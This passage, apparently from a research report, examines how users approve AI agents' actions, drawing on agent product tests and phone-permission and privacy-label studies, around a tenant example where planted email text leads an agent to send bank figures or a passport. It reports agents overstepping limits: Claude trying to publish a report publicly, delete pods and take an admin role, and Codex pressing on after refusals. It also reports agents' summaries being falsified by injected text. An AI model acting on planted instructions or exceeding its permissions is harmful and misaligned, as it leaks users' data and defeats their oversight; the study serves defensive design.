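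Every addition takes time to read. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 16 seconds with a short description of the action and 39 seconds with the full history. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies 22 agent systems and describes the same trade-off between giving people too little detail to oversee the agent and giving them so much that they are overwhelmed. It also warns that agents might subtly steer users towards approval. This is a reason to have the runtime compose the request from its own records.

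Confirmations can vary in length. For the harmless email, the recipient and the one-sentence message are enough. The runtime could add sources and a consequence when a label check fails, or when the agent made the attachment itself. Users would then get the longer confirmation mostly for requests that might need it, although labels that spread too widely would also trigger it for many harmless emails.

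### What software practitioners read and what they want

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. These people should understand a technical request better than most users, yet only 47.7% believed they read requests carefully. A third said they skim. Some look for one detail, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%), and 20.6% approve by default.

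Their answers about what makes them grant a request correspond to several of the facts above:

- 81.3% are more likely to agree if the scope of the access is clearly limited.
- 67.3% are less likely to agree if the request doesn't fit the task.
- 76.6% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.
- 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% would never give it email or other personal information.

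On that last point, most of them would never have let an agent near the landlord's email in the first place.

Asked what they would like, 57.9% of respondents chose lasting records or audit logs, 56.1% finer control over permissions, and 45.8% a clearer view of what the agent had accessed. One interviewee imagined a picture of the file system showing "where it went, where it passed through, what it saw". This is effectively provenance, but hardly anyone was asking for longer prompts, since logs are read afterwards and finer controls set limits beforehand. One respondent wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay attention all the time. More information isn't always welcome either, as 42.1% said they sometimes skim or skip the agent's displayed reasoning because they are short of time, tired or overloaded.

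One practitioner in the interviews also couldn't tell whether Codex was respecting earlier refusals. The practitioner had turned down several of its requests while debugging, and after a while Codex stopped asking but carried on with a new approach. Salerno and colleagues want products to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. In the landlord case, "don't attach this file" would leave the agent free to paste the figures into the message, while "don't send my landlord anything from my bank statements" would rule that out too.

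The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, and many were recruited through professional contacts and online communities. Their answers are better evidence of what programmers want than of what would help someone renting a flat.

### What current products show

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent was running, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules. None let users label data as trusted or untrusted, though eight academic papers dealt with such labels. Wang and colleagues suspect that the labels don't match the way people think about their data. This finding covers only labels that users attach or edit, so the products may or may not display the origin of data automatically.

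Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They connected the agents to an email account or a folder made for the tests and tried each permission setting in turn. None of the five let users set security labels. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission setting covered. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.

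They also found that the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the permission for creating drafts was set to "Needs approval". The log recorded that no approval was required. They reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic in July. A draft does little harm until somebody sends it, but anyone who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked each time, and the only other options were "Always allow" and "Blocked".

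One prompt gave users the wrong idea of how long a permission would last, which is a consequence a good confirmation should include. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, asked for permission to delete files and indicated that the permission would end with the task. Michael and Roesner found that an old session kept the permission and could use it again if the user returned to that session. As far as they could tell, the user had no way to withdraw the permission within the app.

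OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) describes Safe Url, a mechanism that detects when something ChatGPT learned in a conversation is about to reach a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and looks for another way to do the task.

According to the January article on links, OpenAI checks web addresses against an index of public pages, which it compiles without access to anyone's conversations. An address already in the index is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets, so the agent may open it automatically. If the address isn't in the index, the agent tries a different site or the user gets a warning. The warning, titled "Check this link is safe", says that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation with another site. It shows the address and lets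 the user copy or open it.

This dialog shows the destination, the exact content and, in general terms, the consequence. It doesn't identify which piece of the conversation is in the link or where the link came from. If this dialog is what OpenAI means by showing the user the information, the user has to find that information in the address. That is easy with "London", but an attacker could encode a document title to look like the random characters in many ordinary addresses.

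The check will also warn about some harmless links, because it looks at whether an address is new rather than at what it contains. Some sites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and for these ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link. The help page advises users to check that they trust the website. This advice is sensible but incomplete, because a trusted site may forward them to another one, as OpenAI's own article explains.

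Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes two kinds of manual approval in the company's browser agent. In the classic side panel, Claude first presents a plan listing the websites it would use and the approach it would take, so the user can see the destinations before the agent has read any page where an attacker might have planted text. The newer panel has no plan. Claude requests approval before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow all actions on that website, or refuse.

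Permission for a website covers any data the agent takes there. On a webmail site, it could cover both the harmless email and the one with the bank figures. Claude is supposed to ask again before it enters potentially sensitive information into a page, so the user would depend on Claude recognising the figures as sensitive. The guide is unclear about the "Skip all approvals" mode. According to one passage, Claude never pauses to ask in this mode, but a later passage lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode.

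Some actions never reach the user for confirmation. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from handling sensitive identity data, so it should not send the passport at all. Anthropic also prohibits it from "completing instructions from emails or web content". Applied strictly, this rule would stop both attacks on the tenant, but it would also stop Claude from using the landlord's new address when his last email asks for that.

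### When a model answers the request

Many of these confirmations have since become rarer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), since 14 August new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have defaulted to auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks tool calls in place of the user. Anthropic made the change after an experiment in which the model caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Users who had set a different default kept it, and large organisations could delay the change. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans.

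When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The reviewer also checks whether an action matches what the user intended. In April, Wang and colleagues found no product that checked this automatically, so that part of their survey is now out of date.

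The reviewer receives facts that would also help a person. Before Claude pushes code to a repository, the reviewer gets information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before Claude runs a command that could discard unsaved changes, the reviewer gets the current state of the files. Anthropic describes these as improvements to the reviewer and doesn't mention adding the same facts to the prompts that people see.

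Anthropic also describes three actions that the reviewer stopped inside the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to shut down processes on about two thousand pods (units of running software) and prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control.

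The fact that would have revealed the problem was the destination in the first case, the consequence in the second and the original request in the third. A person who saw that fact next to the pending action would have had a good chance of stopping it. None of the three cases depended on knowing where the contents of a file with an innocuous name had come from, so they don't show how the reviewer would deal with the tenant's bank statements.

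## What did people understand of permission prompts on phones?

Phone users have been answering permission requests for well over a decade, so there is far more evidence about them than about the users of AI agents. Android and iOS, the operating systems on most smartphones, let an app use the camera, the contacts or the owner's location only if the owner agrees. Android used to request all permissions when a person installed an app. Since version 6.0, released in October 2015, Android apps have had to ask while running, as iPhone apps already did. Developers can also explain why they want the data. Asking while the app is running and explaining the request both give the user more context, and researchers have studied how people used it.

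### A list before installation

Under the old Android system, a person who tapped "Download" saw a page listing what the app would be able to do. They could accept the whole list or do without the app.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied whether people read the permissions page. They surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps, and then watched 25 people in a coffee shop install apps on their own phones. The researchers asked these 25 to install an app that finds discount coupons, but didn't mention security because that might have made them more careful than usual. Of the 24 who had installed apps by themselves before, four looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew about them, and ten had never noticed them. In the survey, 17.5% recalled looking at the permissions the last time they had downloaded an app. People tend to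 exaggerate their caution in surveys, and 24 is a small group, but both methods gave a figure of about 17%.

People could read the list and still misunderstand it. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow, and only eight of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, though 53% of answers included at least one correct option. The large category headings above each permission seem to have caused many of the mistakes. For example, the permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money". Of the 83 people who were asked about it, 30 correctly chose "Place phone calls", but 27 thought the app could charge purchases to their credit card.

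People had particular trouble working out what an app could not do. Felt and colleagues asked the coffee-shop participants whether an app they had recently used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. One participant, who had done some Android programming, got it wrong because he didn't know whether sending texts required a separate permission. He would have needed to know which of Android's 134 permissions were missing from the app's list.

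Felt and colleagues recommended that Android describe risks instead of resources, for example "use your data plan" instead of "full Internet access", which is close to stating a consequence. More warning text isn't enough by itself, though. In *Studying the Effectiveness of Android Application Permissions Requests*, Benton, Camp and Garg added a text warning to the permissions page and found the page ineffective with or without it, while the app's download count had a strong effect. In the coffee shop study, too, 22 of 25 participants consulted reviews before installing an app, and six said they had at some point learned about permissions from reviews or news articles.

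### Asking at the moment of use

Someone who has just opened a map app can guess why it needs their location more easily than someone reading a list of permissions on an installation page. In *How to Ask For Permission* (2012), Felt, Egelman and colleagues proposed guidelines for deciding which permissions a phone should ask users about at the time of use. They identified 12 such permissions on Android, including those for reading text messages and finding the phone's location, and thought the system could grant most of the others automatically.

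Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, tested how much it matters when an app uses a permission. They gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. The phones recorded 27 million requests for protected resources, three quarters of them from apps that gave no sign of running. The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, participants looked through their screenshots, learned what the app had accessed, and said whether they would have prevented it.

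The 36 participants would have blocked 29% of the 243 requests from apps that were visible on the screen, and 43% of the 180 requests from apps that were not. Thirty would have blocked at least one request. For about half of the requests they objected to, they said the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one said. For about a third, they considered the data too private. The participants were judging whether the request fitted the task, as the tenant has to do with the passport scan.

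Participants made their judgements with incomplete knowledge. Before learning the answer, they tried to choose from five options what the app in the screenshot was accessing. They were right for 44% of the requests from visible apps and 29% of those from invisible ones, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. Wijesekera and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have been wrong about what an app needed.

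Asking every time was impractical because apps used the 12 permissions 213 times an hour per person, or about once every 17 seconds. Phones therefore ask the first time an app wants a certain kind of data and apply the answer from then on. A user who shares their location with an app to find the nearest bus stop may also be letting it track their trip home. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) reports that 57.9% of the 309 app users surveyed had never removed a permission.

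### How well does the first answer predict the next?

Two years later, some of the same researchers measured how often such a rule goes wrong. For *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), 131 people carried modified phones for an average of 32 days. Once a day, the phone asked its owner whether they would have allowed a request that an app had just made. The prompt made clear that the answer would have no effect. Participants said they would have refused 60% of the 4,224 requests they were asked about.

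The researchers then checked whether each person's later answers for a given app and permission agreed with their first answer. For the median participant, they agreed about 85% of the time. The old system, which allowed everything after installation, would have matched people's wishes only 25% of the time.

These medians combine two different groups. About half of the participants (53%), whom Wijesekera and colleagues call Defaulters, either allowed at least nine requests in ten or refused at least nine in ten. Whether the app was visible did not significantly affect their answers. The others, the Contextuals, varied their answers and took visibility into account. The first answer predicted later ones 93% of the time for Defaulters but only 64% of the time for Contextuals, so a standing rule based on the first answer works less well for people who consider the circumstances.

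Asking separately about requests from visible and invisible apps didn't improve accuracy in the researchers' simulation, and it raised the number of prompts from about 12 to 16 per person. People refused requests from invisible apps more often on average, but an app's invisibility wasn't enough to predict what a particular person would want.

A statistical model that combined a person's earlier answers with the visibility of the app, the app in the foreground and other users' answers did better than the first-answer rule. After 12 prompts, it matched people's decisions 96.8% of the time. The improvement was smaller for Contextuals, for whom the model made 43% fewer errors than the first-answer rule. That would put its accuracy for them at about 80%.

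In this study, "accuracy" means how often the model's decisions matched what people said they wanted. If someone allowed every request, including one from a thief, a model that allowed everything would score 100% for that person. Wijesekera and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to manipulate the model. That was a reasonable limit for a study of phones, but an attacker who plants text for an agent to read can try to make an action look like ones the user has approved before.

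### Does it matter what an explanation says?

App developers can add a sentence, called a purpose string, to an iPhone permission request to explain why they want the data. *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior* (Tan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) compared requests with and without purpose strings. According to Xu's course presentation on the experiment, *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*, 568 participants approved 74% of requests with a purpose string and 66% of those without.

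Tan and colleagues also invented an app named Party Planner and showed people its permission request with one of 14 purpose strings. Participants rated some of these reasons more highly than others, but the wording had no significant effect on whether they approved. Xu takes this to mean that people like to see a reason but usually don't care about its content or don't understand it. That may be too strong, because if the roughly 700 participants were spread evenly over the 14 versions, about 50 people saw each one, and a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups that small. Still, participants couldn't have checked any of the reasons, because the app didn't exist.

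*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) varied when apps asked for permission and whether they explained the request first. Its 473 participants, recruited online, each used four interactive imitations of real apps, with a goal for each app, such as setting up a conference call. One app asked for a permission as soon as it opened, and another asked when a feature needed it. The other two did the same but gave an explanation first. Each explanation began "This app requires access to your…", followed by the type of data and the purpose.

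People granted 74% of requests made at the start without an explanation, and 92% of those made when the permission was needed and with an explanation. Giving an explanation multiplied the odds of approval by 2.7, while asking at the point of need multiplied them by 1.5. People who saw an explanation also felt better informed.

Many participants hadn't taken in the explanations given for permission requests. When Elbitar and colleagues asked what the explanation had been about, 49% of the answers were at least partly correct and 45% were unrelated to it. The explanations still affected approvals among people who remembered at least one, so inattention can't account for the whole effect. Every explanation followed the same pattern and gave a sensible purpose, so the experiment can't show whether a poor reason would have worked as well.

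Outside the laboratory, developers often explain permission requests poorly or not at all. Elbitar and colleagues examined 2,569 permission requests in popular Android apps and found explanations for 16% of them. About half of these explanations gave only vague purposes, such as "to work perfectly".

The same pattern appears in everyday use. *A Large Scale Study of Users Behaviors, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,719 Android users in ten countries and regions for 30 days, recording their decisions and asking for their reasons. People refused requests with an explanation about half as often as requests without one. They were more than twice as likely to refuse an unexpected request as an expected one. Cao and colleagues adjusted for other factors, but developers chose which requests to explain, and those who explain may also make more reasonable requests.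 The randomised experiments are better evidence that the explanation itself makes a difference.

More recent work gives wording a larger role. *The Power of Words* (2025) collected 720 sentences from explanations in popular apps and tested combinations of phrases on 960 people. It concludes that developers should favour particular phrasings to improve users' decisions. Elbitar, Khodayari and colleagues (2025) compared explanations on websites with records of Chrome users' decisions, and also report that different explanations affected decisions differently. The content of an explanation therefore probably matters, but a reason can raise approvals without users remembering it, and they often have no way to check it.

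### Who wrote the explanation?

On Android and iOS, the operating system displays the permission request, but the app's developer writes the explanation. In 2021, Elbitar and colleagues asked participants who had provided the explanation. 57% correctly named the developer, and 37% thought it was the operating system. The explanations had a standard design, which may have added to the confusion. The researchers suggest starting each explanation with the app's name, as in "Party Planner says:". Their study did not cover malicious developers, who would benefit most from users attributing the explanation to the operating system.

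Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, studied what the operating system itself could tell people, since developers may leave out details that users would object to. They analysed the permission settings of 4,636 Android users, interviewed 20 people and surveyed 1,559. Of the kinds of extra information they tested, learning whether an app accesses data in the background helped users most, and learning what share of other users had granted the permission helped least.

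The finding about background access is consistent with Wijesekera and colleagues' 2015 study, in which people objected more often to access by apps they couldn't see. The operating system can also detect background access itself, without relying on the developer to report it honestly. The other finding is a little surprising, given how much Benton and colleagues' participants relied on download counts. Perhaps popularity helps people choose an app but is of little use in deciding whether that app should have their contacts.

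### Approving more, or choosing better?

A rise in approvals from 74% to 92% is an improvement if the requests are harmless. The apps in Elbitar and colleagues' experiment asked for permissions they had a use for, so the increase is roughly an increase in the legitimate approval rate. The experiment included no harmful requests, so it could not measure the unsafe approval rate. If explanations make people more willing to approve any request, both rates will rise.

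A little evidence supports this. In a randomised experiment, *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026) found that most participants allowed even a wallpaper app to access their location. A wallpaper app could use location to show the local weather, for example, so not all of these approvals were necessarily unsafe. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people refuse requests that don't fit the task. The alarm clock's owner objected when a researcher asked about a screenshot in an exit survey, with nothing at stake.

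The setting probably explains some of the variation in refusal rates between studies. Participants in the 2017 field study would have refused 60% of requests, while participants in Elbitar and colleagues' study refused 8% to 26%. Refusing had no consequences in the field study, whereas participants in the second study needed the permission to complete a task they had been given in the app. The comparison is rough because the kinds of data also differed. Someone waiting for an agent to finish a job is more like a participant in the second study.

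### From a named app to a single flow

A phone's prompt asks whether a named app may use a kind of data. An agent's confirmation usually asks about a single action, such as sending a particular file to a particular recipient. This makes the decision easier in some ways, because the user can see the attachment and address and doesn't have to imagine everything an app might do with "storage". An agent that sends a few messages a day can also ask about each one, whereas apps read location too often for a phone to ask every time. A programming agent that runs hundreds of commands is closer to the phone in this respect. Most of the other differences make the user's decision harder.

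| | Phone permission | Agent confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the access or action? | The app's developer | Perhaps the user, perhaps whoever wrote an email that the agent read |
| Who explains it? | The developer | The agent, which may be repeating an attacker's words, or the runtime |
| What can other people contribute? | Reviews and download counts for the same app | Very little, because nobody else has received this request |
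| What follows from a mistaken approval? | The app can use the data until the user withdraws permission | The data may be gone at once |

One useful warning sign for phone users was that the app asking for data wasn't the one they were using. With an agent, this sign can mislead them. The request to send the passport scan comes from the agent the tenant is using, in the middle of the task the tenant set, so it would pass the phone user's test. The tenant can't see the email that put the passport into the plan. A line stating that the idea came from this email would be the nearest equivalent to showing that an app is running in the background.

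The phone experiments also give reason to be wary of letting an agent justify its own requests. Suppose the confirmation for the passport email included the sentence "Your landlord requires identification with move-in notices", which the attacker wrote and the agent passed on. Like Elbitar and colleagues' explanations, it gives a type of data and a sensible purpose, and it would probably raise approvals too. Putting "The agent says:" in front would help less than naming an app's developer does, since people have presumably chosen an agent they trust. The runtime could show where the claim came from. Shen and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that people would find this useful, though their study tested apps, not attacks.

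Some of the more discouraging results probably apply to AI agents' confirmation requests too. People who misunderstood a permission because of its heading can also misunderstand a label such as "private" or "untrusted". Differences between people will also remain large. In Elbitar and colleagues' experiment, these differences accounted for about half of the variation in decisions.

The Defaulters are the greatest concern. Many of those in the 2017 study refused nearly everything, which was easy because their phones kept working anyway. An agent is useless to someone who refuses everything it proposes, so that person will either stop using it or start approving. If many of the remaining users answer by fixed habit, they will mostly choose "Approve", and a line about where the attachment came from will help only those who still read the request before answering.

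## Can non-experts read labels and pictures of data flows?

Users who read a confirmation still have to understand it. "The agent read your bank statements before it made the attachment" is a short description of a data flow, and researchers have tested such descriptions on ordinary people for well over a decade. Most of the tests concern websites and phone apps that collect data routinely, so although they are good evidence of what people can understand, they are weaker evidence of whether people would stop one bad transfer.

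### A nutrition label for privacy

*A "Nutrition Label" for Privacy* (2009), by Patrick Kelley and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, presents websites' privacy policies in a table modelled on food nutrition labels, which put the same facts in the same place on every product. The table has a row for each type of information, such as contact details or purchases, and columns for what the company does with it and who else gets it. Colours show whether the company does this, doesn't do it, or gives the user a choice. A reader can check one cell to find out whether a shop passes purchase records to other companies, instead of reading several pages of legal prose.

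A follow-up study with 789 participants compared five formats: the table, a shorter table, a short standardised text, a conventional policy, and a layered policy, which puts a summary in front of the full text. According to the abstract in the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Advisory Board Member Lorrie Cranor Submits CUPS Reports to FTC*, the standardised formats helped people find information faster and more accurately. One of those formats was plain text, so the benefit may come as much from standard wording as from the table layout.

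Summaries can also make people faster and less accurate. *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, 2009) tested layered policies, a standardised report and conventional policies on 749 internet users. Participants didn't reliably understand companies' practices from any of the formats. They answered questions faster with layered policies than with conventional ones, but got more wrong. A confirmation with a short summary and a "details" link is also a layered notice, and can lead to the same mistakes if the important fact is behind the link.

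In these experiments, people looked for answers to questions the researchers had asked. The tenant first has to think of the question, such as "Does this attachment contain my salary?", which is harder than finding the right cell in a table.

### Labels in the app stores

Apple began requiring privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020, and Google made them mandatory for Android apps in July 2022. Lorrie Cranor, one of the researchers behind the original label, was excited by the announcements, but she wrote in Communications of the ACM that the first iPhone labels disappointed her. Apple hadn't placed them prominently, their terms were confusing, and they often seemed inconsistent with the apps' privacy policies.

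Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?*, interviewed 24 iPhone users while they read the labels of two food apps, Chipotle and DoorDash. The researchers asked them to explain terms such as "Identifiers" and "Product Interaction", and the difference between "Data Linked to You" and "Data Used to Track You". The labels' structure and terms confused people, and the labels were not connected to the settings users could have used to control their data. Participants largely agreed that such information should be available, according to SoS-VO's summary of the study, *Study Reveals iOS Privacy Labels Miss the Mark*, but many misread the labels.

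Labels still affect people who only partly understand them. Balash, Ali and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,505 people online for *I would not install an app with this label*. Many entries on Apple's labels made participants think an app was riskier and feel less willing to install it. One such entry showed that the app collects financial information and links it to the user. Yet participants had trouble with words such as "linked", "track" and "diagnostics", so their reactions look more like general wariness than good judgement.

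Google's labels have sections that the user taps to open. In the interviews for *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2024), most users missed important information because they didn't open the sections. They were also surprised by what Google's definition of data collection leaves out. But a better layout helps. In *Exploring Expandable-Grid Designs to Make iOS App Privacy Labels More Usable* (Zhang, Klucinec and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about an app more accurately and faster with a coloured grid much like Kelley's than with Apple's label.

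No layout can correct a false entry, and app developers fill in the labels themselves. Zhang and Feng's paper cites research in which developers found this difficult and made mistakes. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (Balash, 2022) draws on weekly snapshots of 1.6 million apps, taken until March 2022. Only 60.5% of the apps had a label, and many of the labels declared that the app collected no data. Some of these declarations are surely true, since a simple calculator needs no data. A label that conflicts with the app's privacy policy isn't necessarily wrong either, because lawyers often write policies to permit more than the app does. But a shopper can't tell whether a "no data collected" label is accurate or the developer was careless or dishonest.

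### Showing people what actually left the phone

In *Little Brothers Watching You* (2013), Rebecca Balebako and colleagues had 19 people try two popular games that often sent the phone's location to other companies. A notification appeared whenever data left the phone, and a summary afterwards listed what data had gone where. Participants had not realised how often the games shared data or with how many companies. The study recorded their understanding and opinions but didn't test whether they would behave differently later.

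A later field study measured how people behaved after getting messages on their own phones. In one example from Carnegie Mellon University, the message was that ten apps, including Facebook and Groupon, had received the person's location 5,398 times in two weeks. Someone whose count was 4,182 replied, "are you kidding me?" After seeing the counts, 58% changed app settings to protect their privacy, according to Sophos' *Do you know how much information your smartphone is giving away*. The message names the data and some of the recipients in one sentence, and people acted on it. However, the high count was what alarmed them, and an agent can do harm with a single email, where there is no high count to show.

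In *Expectation and Purpose*, Lin, Amini and colleagues (2012) asked 179 Android users about the hundred most downloaded apps. For each app and type of data, about 20 people said whether they expected the app to use the data, guessed why it did, and rated how comfortable they were with this. Only 5% expected the Brightest Flashlight app to use their approximate location. Across all apps, the less people expected a use of data, the less comfortable they were with it (a correlation of 0.91).

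People were poor at guessing why apps used their data, even though they were paid to read each app's description first. When an app used the contact list for its main function, 56% guessed correctly. When an app used the phone's ID number only for advertising or market analysis, 22% guessed correctly and 58% had no idea.

A second group learned the purpose instead of guessing it, and on average felt more comfortable about all four types of data in the study. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average comfort rating for a dictionary app's use of location was −0.83 among people who guessed the purpose and 0.80 among those who learned that the app showed which words others nearby were looking up. Sometimes the second group was more comfortable even though people in the first group had guessed the purpose correctly, so part of the effect seems to be relief at no longer having to wonder.

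Lin and colleagues then redesigned the Android permissions page. They replaced "coarse (network) location" with "approximate location", added purposes, left out minor permissions, and listed the most surprising uses first, with the share of users surprised by each. People who saw the new page scored between 0.86 and 0.95 out of 1 on questions about what five apps accessed, compared with between 0.58 and 0.75 for those who saw the standard page, and took no longer to read it. When explaining whether they would recommend Toss It, a game about throwing paper into a bin, 13 of the 20 people who saw the new page mentioned privacy, compared with four of the 20 who saw the standard page. For Pandora, a music app, three people in each group mentioned it.

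The redesign changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much the plain wording contributed. For example, the new page had fewer entries, which also makes questions about it easier to answer. Lin and colleagues counted how many people raised privacy as a reason. This count is closer to measuring a decision than a comfort rating is, but it still doesn't measure one.

### When people can see who gets the data

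*Better the Devil You Know* (Van Kleek, Liccardi and colleagues, 2017) tested five displays with thirty people in Britain, who chose between pairs of invented apps that did the same job and had the same ratings. The data flows were real, recorded from the traffic of popular apps. The first four displays were the standard Android permissions, the permissions with purposes added, a list of the internet addresses that received data, and the companies behind those addresses. The fifth was personalised and separated companies that would be new recipients from those that already got data from apps the participant used.

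| Display | Disagreement between participants | Average time | Confidence (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 60% | 35 seconds | 0.27 |
| Permissions and purposes | 30% | 48 seconds | 0.62 |
| Internet addresses | 4% | 53 seconds | 0.70 |
| Named companies | 9% | 57 seconds | 0.78 |
| Named companies, personalised | 21% | 70 seconds | 0.74 |

When participants saw only the permissions, many thought the two apps looked the same, and some chose the one with the nicer name. When they could see recipients, they mostly chose the app that shared data with fewer of them. Their choices changed as well as their opinions, but the apps were imaginary and the choices had no real consequences for participants.

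It is less clear that the choices were better. Van Kleek and colleagues point out that confidence can be misplaced and that people disagree about what a good privacy decision is. Counting the companies that receive data is quick and leads to agreement, but it would favor an app that sends everything to one company over an app that sends only the phone's model number to five. The type of data had no significant effect on which app people chose. People talked about the type of data most when they saw only permissions, and rarely when they could see the companies.

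A display that draws attention to the recipient would therefore help with the passport email, but much less with the bank-statement email, where the problem is the data.

### Choosing the words

Van Kleek and colleagues' results support naming recipients in terms people recognise. Internet addresses changed choices about as much as company names did, but only one participant found the address display the most helpful, while about half preferred the personalised one. One person said that seeing "a website rather than company information" alarmed them. Several participants wanted to know who an unfamiliar company was or what country it was in, so a name the reader doesn't recognise isn't enough. An agent's confirmation can do better by saying "your landlord", which means more to a tenant than a company profile does.

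The personalised display shows whether a recipient will learn anything new, which the recipient's name alone can't show. Some participants reasoned that Google already had their data, so giving it more would make little difference. Others objected that "just because another app is doing it doesn't make it ok". An agent's request would have to compare the particular data being sent with what the recipient already has. A landlord may have a tenant's name and phone number but not their salary, so "You have emailed this person before" would reassure the tenant without showing whether the message discloses anything new.

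Adding purposes to the permissions more than doubled participants' confidence in Van Kleek and colleagues' study and added only 13 seconds of reading time. But purposes are the hardest part to verify. Lin and colleagues could measure which data an app sent and where, but they had to infer the purpose from this record and their knowledge of advertising networks. Similarly, an agent's runtime can record that the agent read the bank statements and is about to email a file, but not why. The user's own request is the only statement of purpose that the runtime can safely quote.

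Types of data need ordinary names. People had trouble understanding "Identifiers", and "Financial Info" could mean anything from a card number to a salary. A confirmation request can be more specific than an app label because it concerns particular files. It can name "your bank statements", and the user will know what those contain.

Measured flows are better evidence than a developer's declaration, but measurement has gaps too. Van Kleek and colleagues recorded about ten minutes of use per app, so they would have missed anything an app sent only after that. They also expected companies to hide their traffic better if displays of data flows became common. A runtime that carries out every tool call can keep a more complete record of what an agent sends.

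### Words or pictures?

It is harder to tell whether a diagram would help. Van Kleek and colleagues offered their company displays as both a table and a flow diagram, in which bands connected apps, companies, types of data and purposes. Participants could use either, so the results don't show which worked better. Four people found the company display too much to take in, and four had reservations about the personalised one, partly because of its complexity.

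Wilkinson, Bahirat and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy at a Glance*, designed eight pictures of apps' data sharing that people could take in quickly, some organised by app and others by type of data. They describe a tension between making a picture readable at a glance and including enough detail. The Behavioural Insights Team's guide to online terms and privacy policies (2019) lists icons for key terms, illustrations, and short pieces of information given at the right time among the techniques that improve understanding. It lists summary tables, shorter texts and simpler language under "mixed evidence", so a shorter confirmation request is not necessarily clearer.

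A diagram is probably worth the space when someone has to compare many flows, such as when choosing between two apps that each send data to a dozen recipients. The bank-statement email involves one file, a few sources and one recipient, which a sentence or short list can show.

### The bank-statement email in one line and in three steps

The following two displays are illustrations that nobody has tested. The first is a single line:

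> The file for your landlord may contain figures from your bank statements, which only you and your bank can read at present.

The second shows the same flow in three steps:

1. The agent read your bank statements and an email.
2. It then made a new file, "move-in details", which may contain information from both.
3. If you approve, your landlord will get this file. At present he can't read your bank statements.

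Both displays name the landlord and the bank statements, and neither uses "private" or "untrusted". They also show what would be new for the recipient, which was the most popular idea in Van Kleek and colleagues' study. The runtime can get this information from the label on the bank statements. Neither display gives a reason for attaching the file, because the only reason came from the planted text.

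The single line is harder to overlook, and the tenant doesn't have to open anything to see it. But it leaves out the email, so a tenant who is puzzled by the attachment gets no hint that someone else might have asked for it. The three steps include that hint, but they take longer to read, and the hint could mislead the tenant. If the landlord planted the text himself, a more precise first step would read "an email from your landlord", and the tenant might assume the landlord had made an ordinary request for the file.

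A tenant who had agreed to a landlord's request for proof of income would see almost the same words and should click "Approve". The display can show tenants that their bank statements are involved, but they have to remember for themselves whether they meant to share them.

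## How can users know that a confirmation shows what will really happen?

The one-line and three-step displays for the bank-statement email help the tenant only if they are true, and the tenant can't check that from the screen. Whether they are true depends on which software wrote them. Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that many coding agents themselves write the summary that the user approves.

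When the agent is working properly, its summary is useful and can reveal a mistake, such as the wrong month in the move-in date. But if planted text misdirects the agent, that text can also control the summary's content.

A summary is evidence of safety only if harmful actions make it less likely. Suppose that one request in 100 is harmful, that the agent gives every harmless request a reassuring summary, and that attackers make sure every harmful one gets the same. By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm after reading the summary are the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio:

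odds after reading = (1/99) × P(summary if harmful) / P(summary if harmless) = (1/99) × 1

The tenant has learned nothing. Asking the agent "Are you sure?" only adds another sentence from the same source.

Researchers at the security company Checkmarx have shown that attackers can falsify coding agents' confirmation dialogs. According to Weng, the vendors the researchers told classified the problem as outside the threats their products defend against.

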